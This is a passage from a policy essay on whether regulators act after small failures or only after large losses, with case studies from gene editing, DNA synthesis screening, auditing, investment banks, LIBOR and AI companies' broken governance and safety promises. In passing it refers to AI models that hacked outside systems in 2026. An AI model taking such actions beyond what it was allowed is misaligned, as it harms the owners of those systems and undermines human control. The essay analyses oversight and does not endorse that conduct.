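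This case also scores 3. The FDA already had the power to stop a trial, which belongs at step 4, so the death mainly led officials to enforce existing duties. The NIH had begun to loosen its review about three years earlier, and the death reversed that trend for a time. Obasogie (2009) argued in *Ten Years Later* that protections for volunteers seemed to be weakening again a decade after the death.

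Hundreds of missed reports had no effect until one death made officials look for them. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes small failures will serve as an early warning. But officials were unaware of most of these failures and knowingly ignored few, because only the people who broke the rule could report the breach.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese ministries had ruled out pregnancies from edited embryos in guidance issued in 2003, but the guidance carried no criminal penalty. Because China had no law against such pregnancies, a court sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

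Work on some of the rules that followed had begun before the announcement. A regulation on human genetic resources took effect in July 2019, but officials had been drafting it for years, and it mainly concerns the collection and export of genetic samples. Legislators had also been writing China's first civil code. In April 2019, five months after the announcement, they added a clause on research involving human genes and embryos, which became Article 1009. It requires such research to obey the law and forbids researchers to endanger health or violate ethical principles. A broader regulation on new biomedical technologies, which health officials first published as a draft in February 2019, took effect in May 2026.

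The new criminal offence is the clearest response to the experiment. Since March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person has faced up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The offence followed the scandal and covers exactly what the scientist did, which the existing law had plainly not been written to address. The case scores 4 if a criminal ban is counted as a power to stop the activity.

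Other countries had legislated without needing a scandal. Germany made it a crime to alter the human germ line, the genes that people pass on to their children, long before anyone could edit an embryo reliably. Since 2015 the US Congress has used annual spending laws to prevent the FDA from considering trials like the one in Shenzhen. China's legislators also faced little organised opposition, because scientists around the world had condemned the experiment, whereas the biologists whom Congress proposed to regulate in 1977 had many defenders.

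### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, which raises the risk that a customer will obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promise to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, check who their customers are and keep records. The US government recommended similar precautions in 2010, but suppliers outside the consortium have been free to skip them.

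Researchers have since tested suppliers by placing orders that should prompt questions, and many suppliers filled them. The failure has been low-stakes so far because no known attack has resulted, but the harm that screening is meant to prevent could be enormous.

The United States again relied on conditions attached to research funding. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 directed agencies to require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. Officials published the details in April 2024, and the requirement was due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the scheme within ninety days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no federal law required every American supplier to screen its orders, and Britain's guidance was voluntary. The European Commission had proposed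 compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal was not yet law.

This case scores 1 because the voluntary guidance became firmer. The tests of suppliers only partly explain that change, since Biden's order mainly responded to the fear that AI would help people misuse biology. A binding rule may still come, and it would be easier to trace to the failed tests if legislators cited them.

### Whether the missing law was a mistake

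Congress saw a breach in 1977 and did nothing, which could still fit the learning hypothesis, because legislators can also learn that a danger is smaller than they had feared. The National Library of Medicine notes that in three decades of recombinant DNA research nobody accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. Strict containment could explain the early safety record, but the NIH repeatedly relaxed its rules. In 1981 it exempted most work with the standard strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. If the original fears had been right, accidents should have become more likely after that.

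Cook-Deegan concludes that heavy-handed regulation would have been a serious error. An agency could loosen guidelines as evidence came in, whereas Congress would have had to amend a law. Even so, most of the scientists involved did not want to go back to purely voluntary rules. When two prominent biologists proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, the NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

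This defence of Congress relies partly on hindsight. Fredrickson argued against judging the Asilomar meeting by whether the hazards imagined there ever appeared, and the same standard ought to apply to the legislators. By 1978 they had good evidence that Kennedy's licensing commission was unnecessary. They had much weaker evidence against the House bill, which would have expired after two years, let officials exempt safe experiments and covered companies that had only promised to comply. The bill would have imposed little burden if the research was safe, and it would have been useful if the scientists were wrong. Congress may therefore not have made a particularly good decision, even though the result was harmless.

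A score of 0 does not always mean a failure to learn, but the absence of a disaster is not enough to justify it. In 1978 officials could point to experiments, public meetings and a funding agency with power over most of the laboratories. AI companies do not depend on government grants in the same way, and after their models hacked outside systems in 2026, it would be hard to argue that the estimated danger is falling.

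## Finance: small failures that went unheeded until large losses

Unlike the epidemic that some biologists feared in the 1970s, large losses in finance did occur, sometimes after a much smaller failure had exposed a related weakness. We can therefore compare how governments responded to the small failure and to the large losses. Selection bias applies here too, because these cases are famous for their losses.

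### Auditors who owned their clients' shares

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. An auditor who owns shares in a client has a reason to overlook bad news. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, therefore barred every partner in an accounting firm from owning shares in any company the firm audited.

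The profession was largely responsible for enforcing such rules itself. In 1977, after a huge railway bankruptcy and a scandal over secret corporate bribes, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether to regulate auditors. The accountants' trade association responded with a scheme in which firms reviewed each other's work and a small Public Oversight Board monitored the reviews. One former SEC official warned in 1978 that the reviews would look like "mutual back scratching". The board's last chairman, Charles Bowsher, described the scheme in Senate testimony of March 2002 as "an alternative to legislation". It clearly forestalled legislation, and Congress left the profession to run its own oversight for 25 years.

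In the late 1990s regulators discovered that accountants in the Tampa office of Coopers & Lybrand owned securities in 44 of the firm's audit clients. Coopers had by then merged into PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which settled with the SEC in January 1999 and called the Tampa breaches "aberrant", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*. The settlement required PwC to investigate itself under an SEC-appointed lawyer.

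PricewaterhouseCoopers first asked its professionals to report their own breaches, then examined the finances of a random sample. Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, counted 8,064 reported breaches by 1,885 people, including 1,301 of the firm's 2,698 partners. In the sample, 173 of 200 partners (86.5 percent) had committed at least one breach, and 155 had failed to report at least one.

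The total makes the breaches sound worse than they were. A partner who held five mutual funds from one client's fund family was counted as having five breaches. PwC attributed 46 percent of the reported breaches to the merger, which had suddenly made shares in the other firm's clients off limits. But about a quarter of the merger classifications that the lawyers checked were wrong. Only two of the 200 sampled partners did audit-related work for a client while holding a forbidden interest linked to it. One had about $20,000 in a mutual fund and spent seven hours on the audit of a company related to the fund. The investigators found no sign that a breach had affected an audit, but they were not looking for one. *Critical of Special Report* (2000), a letter to the editor of the Journal of Accountancy, noted that even Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had called most of the breaches minor and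 inadvertent.

The report did more damage to the case for self-policing, because most partners had broken a simple rule and most had then failed to admit it when asked.

### The diluted rule of 2000

Levitt asked the other four of the "Big Five" accounting firms to check their own past compliance, and the Journal of Accountancy reported that all of them agreed. In return, the SEC promised not to punish any but the most serious breaches they found. The Public Oversight Board planned its own reviews of the largest firms, but it depended on money from the section of the trade association whose members it oversaw. On 3 May 2000 that section's director, Brumbeloe (2000), told the board in a letter that the section would not pay for the reviews until both sides had agreed to them. Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant at the time, later recalled in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Lynn Turner on Legislation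 That Would Eliminate the PCAOB* that the profession had withheld all the board's funding, but in the letter Brumbeloe refused only the charges for the special reviews. On either account, the profession used its control of the money to obstruct the board that oversaw it. The Public Oversight Board's *About the POB* (2003) nevertheless says that the power to set its own budget assured the board's independence.

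Levitt was more worried about consulting than about partners' shares. An accounting firm that earns large consulting fees from a company may not want to upset that company's managers over an audit. According to the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, consulting and similar services brought in half of the Big Five's revenue by 1999, up from 13 percent in 1981. In 2000 the SEC proposed to stop firms from selling many of these services to companies they audited.

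In April 2000, before the SEC had published the proposal, the House committee that oversaw the agency sent Levitt a letter warning of possible hearings, which he took as a threat (reproduced in Frontline's *letter from house commerce committee*). Levitt told reporters that senators had also threatened to cut off the SEC's funding if it went ahead (Salon, 2002). Three of the big firms lobbied Congress to block any rule before two of them accepted a compromise, according to Investment Executive's *Accounting firms, SEC agree on rule to limit conflicts of interest*.

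The final rule of November 2000 restricted some services but left firms free to sell many others to their audit clients. In *Opening Statement by Arthur Levitt* (2002), the former SEC chairman asked senators to reconsider two abandoned limits, on auditors installing a client's computer systems and on doing its internal audits. Miller had told accountants in *SEC Votes On Auditor independence Rule; Small Firms Protected* (2000) that avoiding a blanket ban on computer work was one of their association's main aims. The SEC did make companies publish how much they paid their auditors for other services, so the rule scores 2 on the outcome scale, or slightly more.

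The PwC report deserves only part of the credit. It had exposed forbidden shareholdings, and the new rule loosened that ban, applying it mainly to people who could influence an audit instead of to every partner in the firm. This was probably sensible, since a partner in Seattle with a few shares in a Miami client posed little danger. But it meant that the SEC dealt with many of the breaches by making similar conduct legal in future. The evidence against consulting was thinner than the evidence of forbidden shareholdings. In 1999 only 4.6 percent of the Big Five's public audit clients paid more for consulting than for the audit, and opponents kept asking for proof that consulting had compromised an audit.

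### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Enron, an energy company with a stock market value of more than $60 billion in 2000, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had misstated its earnings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. The disclosure rule of 2000 had made this public. Turner testified in *Prepared Statement of Mr. Lynn E. Turner* (2002) that published consulting fees were "generating an outcry for action" and that nobody was asking for conclusive proof any more. The weak rule had not prevented the disaster, but it gave reformers evidence to use afterwards.

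It is also unclear whether the stronger proposal would have saved Enron, because Andersen would still have had a very large audit fee to protect. The PwC report concerned a different firm and a different kind of conflict, so it was a warning about self-policing in general and could not have pointed anyone to Enron.

In January 2002, the new SEC chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for another private oversight body. Bowsher (2002) complained to Pitt that the Public Oversight Board had learned the plan's outline from the trade association shortly before the announcement. The board voted to disband, and Bowsher then asked Congress for a regulator that the profession neither funded nor controlled.

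Even after Enron, a strong law was far from certain. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* describes how the House passed a mild bill in April and Senator Paul Sarbanes had to cancel a committee vote in May because he lacked the votes. Sarbanes won over Mike Enzi, the Senate's only accountant, by agreeing to keep parts of inspection reports and disciplinary cases confidential. The committee approved the bill 17 to 4 in June, but Senate leaders had no time for it until September, and supporters feared that public anger would fade by then. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 three weeks later.

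The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, writes their standards and can bar a firm from auditing public companies. It also banned auditors from doing the computer and internal-audit work for their audit clients that Levitt had failed to ban in 2000. The outcome scores 4, two steps above the response to the earlier, smaller failure.

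### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

In 2004 the SEC created a supervision programme for the largest American investment banks. It already regulated their brokerage businesses, but it had no clear authority over the parent companies. A bank that joined let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, its brokerage could use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital it needed, which generally produced a lower figure. Joining also spared the banks from restrictions in Europe, where a new directive required foreign groups to show that a home regulator supervised them. Unlike most AI pledges, the programme was run by a regulator, but a bank could leave whenever it liked.

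Bear Stearns, which held a large stock of mortgage securities, joined the SEC's voluntary supervision program in November 2005 and collapsed in March 2008. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that SEC staff had seen many of the dangers beforehand. They knew that the bank's mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, that it had borrowed heavily, and that some of its risk managers knew little about mortgage securities, but they did not make it reduce its holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also admitted four of the program's five banks before it finished inspecting them. The failure of two Bear Stearns hedge funds in June 2007 was a smaller and very public warning, but the staff did not then reassess the bank's plan for communicating in a crisis.

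Bear Stearns met the programme's main rules, including the capital requirement and the liquidity requirement, which was meant to ensure that a bank could survive a year without unsecured loans. But in March 2008 lenders refused to give it even short-term loans backed by good collateral, a possibility the liquidity requirement had not allowed for. The failure came more from weak standards and timid supervisors than from a broken promise. The inspector general declined to say that poor oversight had caused the collapse, because the audit had not tried to establish the cause.

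Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told senators on 23 September 2008 that voluntary regulation doesn't work, as InvestmentNews reported in *Cox* (2008), and he repeated the point three days later when he closed the programme. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he explained that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's perceived mandate. By then the closure was a formality, because Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* noted that no investment bank holding companies were left to supervise.

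Agency heads rarely disown a voluntary scheme so plainly, but Cox had a motive. Blaming the lack of a legal mandate shifted attention from the staff's inaction to Congress, which Cox had repeatedly asked for more authority. Compulsory supervision did not guarantee a bank's safety either. The Federal Reserve had full authority over Citigroup, which still needed a government rescue that November.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 put the largest financial companies under compulsory Federal Reserve supervision and stopped Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley from escaping it by giving up their banking licences. If two-thirds of a council of regulators agree, the Federal Reserve can order a company that gravely threatens financial stability to end an activity. The Act scores 4. The warnings before March 2008 score 0, but most were in confidential SEC files, so only the SEC could have acted on those.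 The collapse of Bear Stearns scores 1 at most, because it led to no law that year, only an agreement under which the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked together with the banks.

### LIBOR, a number that banks supplied themselves

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) set the interest on mortgages, company loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day a panel of banks told the British Bankers' Association what they thought they would pay to borrow from other banks. The association discarded the highest and lowest answers and published the average of the rest. No law governed the process. During a crisis, a high figure would make a bank look weak, so banks had a reason to give low ones.

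In April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that bankers suspected each other of misreporting. The association threatened to expel any bank that misreported, and brought forward a review of the rate. On 1 June Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, sent the governor of the Bank of England a list of suggested reforms, including ways to reduce banks' incentive to misreport. The association tightened its oversight that year but kept the basic method and remained in charge. This scores 1.

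Internal auditors at Britain's financial regulator concluded in 2013 that its staff had also received information about low LIBOR submissions during the crisis and had paid too little attention to it, partly because LIBOR was outside their formal responsibilities. Staff were also dealing with a banking collapse, which makes the lapse more understandable.

The press reports did, however, prompt the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, to begin investigating in 2008. It eventually found that traders had been asking colleagues to adjust submissions to make the traders' own bets profitable, which the newspapers had not reported. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about £290 million, and its chief executive resigned within a week. The British government commissioned a review, which recommended in September that LIBOR be regulated by law.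 Parliament was already considering a large financial services bill, so ministers could add the new rules to it. From April 2013, firms needed official permission to run LIBOR or submit rates to it, and lying to influence it was a specific crime. This scores 3.

LIBOR only partly fits the pattern of small warnings followed by large losses. Nobody could say how much the false rates had cost the public, since a low rate hurts lenders and helps borrowers. The pressure for reform came from fines and embarrassing messages between traders, rather than from bankruptcies as in the other cases. The fines were imposed and the messages came to light only because an agency had followed up the early warning for four years.

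### Richard Whitney and the shotgun behind the door

The Richard Whitney case of 1938 shows that a regulator can sometimes get reform from a small loss. Whitney was president of the New York Stock Exchange from 1930 to 1935 and led Wall Street's fight against federal regulation. To keep his failing brokerage going, he stole securities from customers, a yacht club and a fund for the families of dead exchange members. The exchange suspended the firm on 8 March 1938, and Whitney went to prison that spring. The sums were trivial compared with what investors had lost since 1929. But an SEC investigation found that some prominent financiers had known of the misconduct for months without reporting it, which embarrassed the exchange because it claimed to police its own members.

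The SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, had three advantages that Levitt lacked in 2000. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 already let the SEC change many of an exchange's rules or suspend its registration. Douglas had publicly told the exchange in November 1937 to reorganise itself or have the SEC do it, and he often said that the government kept a shotgun behind the door. He also had a finished plan to work from, because a committee that the exchange appointed under this pressure had recommended in January 1938 that it replace its unpaid president with a salaried one and add public representatives. After Whitney's exposure, the old guard could hardly argue that members needed no supervision, and the members approved the reorganisation by an enormous majority.

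The scandal cannot have started the reform under the timing test, because the plan was about six weeks old when Whitney's firm failed, but it probably sped up the reform and removed the opposition. The outcome scores only 1 because the exchange rewrote its own rules and Congress passed nothing. That score understates the result, since the SEC could already enforce much of what mattered. But Congress had given the SEC its powers after the crash of 1929, so the small failure of 1938 was effective partly because of a very large earlier one.

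### Why some failures get attention

| Case | After the cheap warning | After the large loss or fines | What reformers already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 2: disclosure of fees and some limits on consulting | 4: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The limits dropped in 2000 and decades of proposals |
| Investment banks | 0: supervisors saw risks and did little | 4: the Dodd-Frank Act | The SEC's requests for legal authority |
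| LIBOR | 1: tighter self-regulation | 3: regulation by law | Geithner's list and a bill already in Parliament |
| New York Stock Exchange | 1: a reorganised exchange under existing law | No later loss to compare | The 1934 Act, a public threat and a finished plan |

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the 1990s, has a theory of focusing events that helps explain the difference. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, it affects a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. Such an event lets people who want change recruit supporters, and makes it harder for their opponents to keep the subject quiet. It has more effect where an organised group already has proposals. For instance, a community of engineers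 and scientists pressed for buildings that were safer in earthquakes, but there was little similar advocacy on hurricanes.

The PwC report was a poor focusing event because it described thousands of small breaches over several years, and no identifiable person had lost money. Enron's collapse was a better one because it was sudden and ruined people who could testify about it. Whitney's theft was also a focusing event, despite the modest loss, because he was famous and his crime suggested that worse might be hidden. The AI agent incidents of 2026 resemble Whitney's case because they caused alarm more through what they implied than through the damage they did. A missed deadline for publishing a safety framework is more like the PwC report.

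The theory explains less about whether a law will pass. Enron met every part of the definition, yet six months later the Senate still hadn't debated the bill, and it advanced only after the WorldCom scandal added pressure. The reasoning can also become circular if an event is called "focusing" only once a law has followed. The theory's claim about ready-made proposals is easier to check. In the auditors' case, senators could take up limits that the SEC had drafted two years earlier. The early warning from a small failure and the unsuccessful push for limits that followed had helped prepare the law, but they weren't enough to get it passed.

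### Are laws made after a crisis bad laws?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2005 that parts of Sarbanes-Oxley were "quack corporate governance". In her view, Congress panics after a crash and adopts remedies that reformers have already been promoting, without asking whether they work. Most of the research she reviewed found no link between worse audits and auditors' consulting work, which the act restricted. Because bad laws are hard to repeal, she proposed that crisis laws expire after some years unless legislators renew them.

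John Coffee of Columbia University replied in 2012 that legislators can seldom pass such laws except after a crash. A small, well-funded industry normally defeats millions of scattered investors, each of whom has little reason to organise. A crash makes investors angry enough to support a politician who takes up their cause. When the anger fades, the industry weakens the law through exemptions, budget cuts and lax enforcement. Coffee thought expiry dates would make this easier, because the industry would only have to block a renewal. His argument closely matches the forestalling model described earlier, with a crash as the event that makes organising worth the effort.

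The SEC Historical Society denies that Sarbanes-Oxley was rushed. Congress drafted, debated and passed it in less than six months, but the Senate committee heard 39 witnesses, and the law drew on some thirty years of studies and failed proposals. This answers only half of Romano's objection, because proposals that had been around for years could still be untested. The case for an independent audit regulator was strong, since the profession's own board had just closed after years of obstruction. The case for banning particular kinds of consulting was weaker, and it was little stronger after Enron than it had been in 2000. The Senate also added thirteen amendments in the week of debate after WorldCom, all of which made the bill tougher. The requirement that companies assess their internal financial controls, which had attracted little debate, cost them many times what the SEC had predicted.

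The charge of haste fits Dodd-Frank less well, since it passed almost two years after Lehman failed. Britain's LIBOR law was quick and fairly narrow, but it partly supports Romano's argument. It put the banks' estimates under official supervision, when the deeper problem was that banks had almost stopped making the loans to each other whose rates LIBOR was meant to measure. In 2017 the regulator announced that it would stop making banks submit rates after 2021, and markets moved to benchmarks based on actual transactions.

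Coffee's claim that reform passes only after a crisis holds for the auditors and the investment banks, and roughly for LIBOR, but it is too strong as a general rule. The New York Stock Exchange reorganised after a minor theft, and Germany's law on hate speech and the American law on children's privacy followed surveys rather than catastrophes. In each of those cases, officials had committed in advance to judging the industry's performance, which gave them a reason to act without a crisis.

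There is stronger evidence that reforms weaken over time. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which was below the new threshold, failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser regime in its own review. Congress also exempted smaller companies from some of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements in 2010, and many newly listed companies in 2012. In 2025 some members of Congress tried unsuccessfully to abolish the PCAOB. Thomson Reuters' *Former Board Members Speak Out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB* records objections to the attempt.

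The board has since begun to retreat on its own. Its chair announced plans to overhaul its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and in August it was preparing to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed to drop a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The new inspections might be better, and the board adopted the outside-expert rule only in 2024, so dropping it would not undo the law of 2002. Auditors still answer, 24 years after that law, to a regulator that can bar them from the work.

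That record supports Coffee's view on expiry dates. If Sarbanes-Oxley had lapsed after five years unless Congress renewed it, the vote would have come in 2007, when companies were complaining loudly about its costs and before the next crash reminded people why the law existed. Testing remedies before a crisis would make Romano's criticism easier to answer. The SEC could have tested its consulting rule in 2000 by comparing the audits of companies that paid large consulting fees with those of companies that did not, but the data became public only after it had settled the rule.

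## Failed boards and abandoned policies at AI companies

William Douglas could reform the New York Stock Exchange after a fairly small scandal because the SEC already had power over it. The main official consequence of OpenAI's board crisis also came through existing law. The board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and lost the fight that followed. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to impose conditions on the company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have abandoned or weakened several other promises since 2019, and officials responded in very few of those cases.

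### Google's ethics council

Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on AI for analysing military drone footage. Google responded with a set of AI principles, and in March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside body to help apply them. According to MIT Technology Review, its eight members were to meet four times a year and write reports on Google's projects. They could advise the company but not block a product.

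The council collapsed over a dispute about its membership. On 1 April employees published an open letter demanding the removal of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, for views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying it "can't function as we wanted" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). The company promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions" (Bergen, 2019, *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*).

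No government responded, so the episode scores 0. It is weak evidence about how governments treat broken promises, because most critics wanted to remove one member rather than give the council more power, and legislators could not turn that complaint into a rule. But it showed how quickly a technology company's employees could bring down an oversight body they disliked.

### The OpenAI board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control and said its primary duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Altman presented the board's control as a safeguard, telling a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him.

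On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. The board rehired Altman within the week, as Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

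OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive without asking investors, and Microsoft had no vote. They could also have refused to take him back. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But they could not make anyone stay. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built the same models under a board with no special duty to humanity, so letting OpenAI collapse would have achieved very little for safety.

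Accounts differ on whether Altman's dismissal concerned safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts can be reconciled, because a board has to be able to trust what the chief executive tells it in order to oversee safety.

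British competition regulators looked into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI that December, but no government responded by changing the rules for AI company boards.

### Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The board's weakness became a legal question in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a conventional public benefit corporation, a profit-making company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would become a separate philanthropic organisation with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security", in the words of Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan. No one outside the business could then have overruled it for the sake of safety, even in theory.

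As a Delaware charity based in California, OpenAI needed both states' attorneys general to agree to this change. Half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank also depended on the restructuring. After the attorneys general objected, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and on 28 October both officials accepted a revised plan, with conditions.

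The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a new product. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board, and that OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

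CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics doubted the deal would achieve much. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was arguably an attempt to do that, but its failure rather supports Weissman's point. Not For Private Gain counted twenty concessions and thought the deal much better than the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

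The conditions don't remove the pressures that defeated the old board. If the safety committee stopped a valuable product, employees could again threaten to leave. But the directors could now cite a legal duty, and a shareholder who sued them over lost profits would have a much weaker case. A state official could also take OpenAI to court for ignoring the conditions. In November 2023, nobody could have taken the company to court just because the directors gave in.

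These duties score 3 on the outcome scale, though they apply to one company and rest on existing law. They don't reach 4 because OpenAI's own committee holds the power to stop a release. The board crisis passes the timing test, and the conditions address part of what failed. But the attorneys general acted because OpenAI had asked for their consent, and they might well have done nothing if OpenAI had kept its old structure.

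### Promises to OpenAI's staff

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

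OpenAI could argue that it had promised to spend the computing power over four years and intended to spend most of it later, although that is hard to reconcile with closing the team after ten months. Five senators asked Altman that July whether the company would honour the pledge. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This sounds more generous, but such efforts could include routine work like making a chatbot polite, and outsiders had no figures to check the claim against. The episode scores 0 because a vaguer promise replaced a fairly precise one.

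Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing the provision, signed by Altman. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses.

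That was a company correcting itself, which scores 1, but others kept pressing the issue. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk in public. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged people from reporting to regulators. California's S.B. 53 later protected certain AI employees who report catastrophic risks, so this is the clearest case of a company's misconduct towards its staff contributing to new law, at step 2. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also voluntarily promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns about the company.

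In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said its investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject that account and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. All three feared that the company's description of the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

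It's too early to judge this case, and an outsider can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what their instructions were. A company does need to protect some secrets, including from evaluators. But the case shows a weakness in arrangements that rely on private evaluators, because California's protections cover reports to officials and within a company but don't clearly cover reports to an organisation like METR.

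### Google and OpenAI add exceptions

In its 2018 AI principles, Google listed what it would not build: weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and technology that broke international law or was likely to cause overall harm. It deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

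Google's new principles commit it to human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. These aims are reasonable, but it is hard to say what would violate them, while a weapons contract would clearly have broken the old promise. Human rights groups objected, but no government acted, so this case scores 0. The governments best placed to hold Google to its promise were also potential customers for the weapons, so they had little reason to complain.

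On the same day, Google published a revised safety framework, in which it said that whether it adopted the safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a more detailed exception to its Preparedness Framework, under which it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

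The last condition makes the clause less alarming than some reactions implied. If every developer followed it, none could weaken its safeguards first, and safeguards would stay where they were. But some developers have no framework, and under OpenAI's rule a single careless rival with a capable model could lower the standard that OpenAI has to exceed. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions were met. No law followed, and the result is again 0.

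### Anthropic's pause commitment

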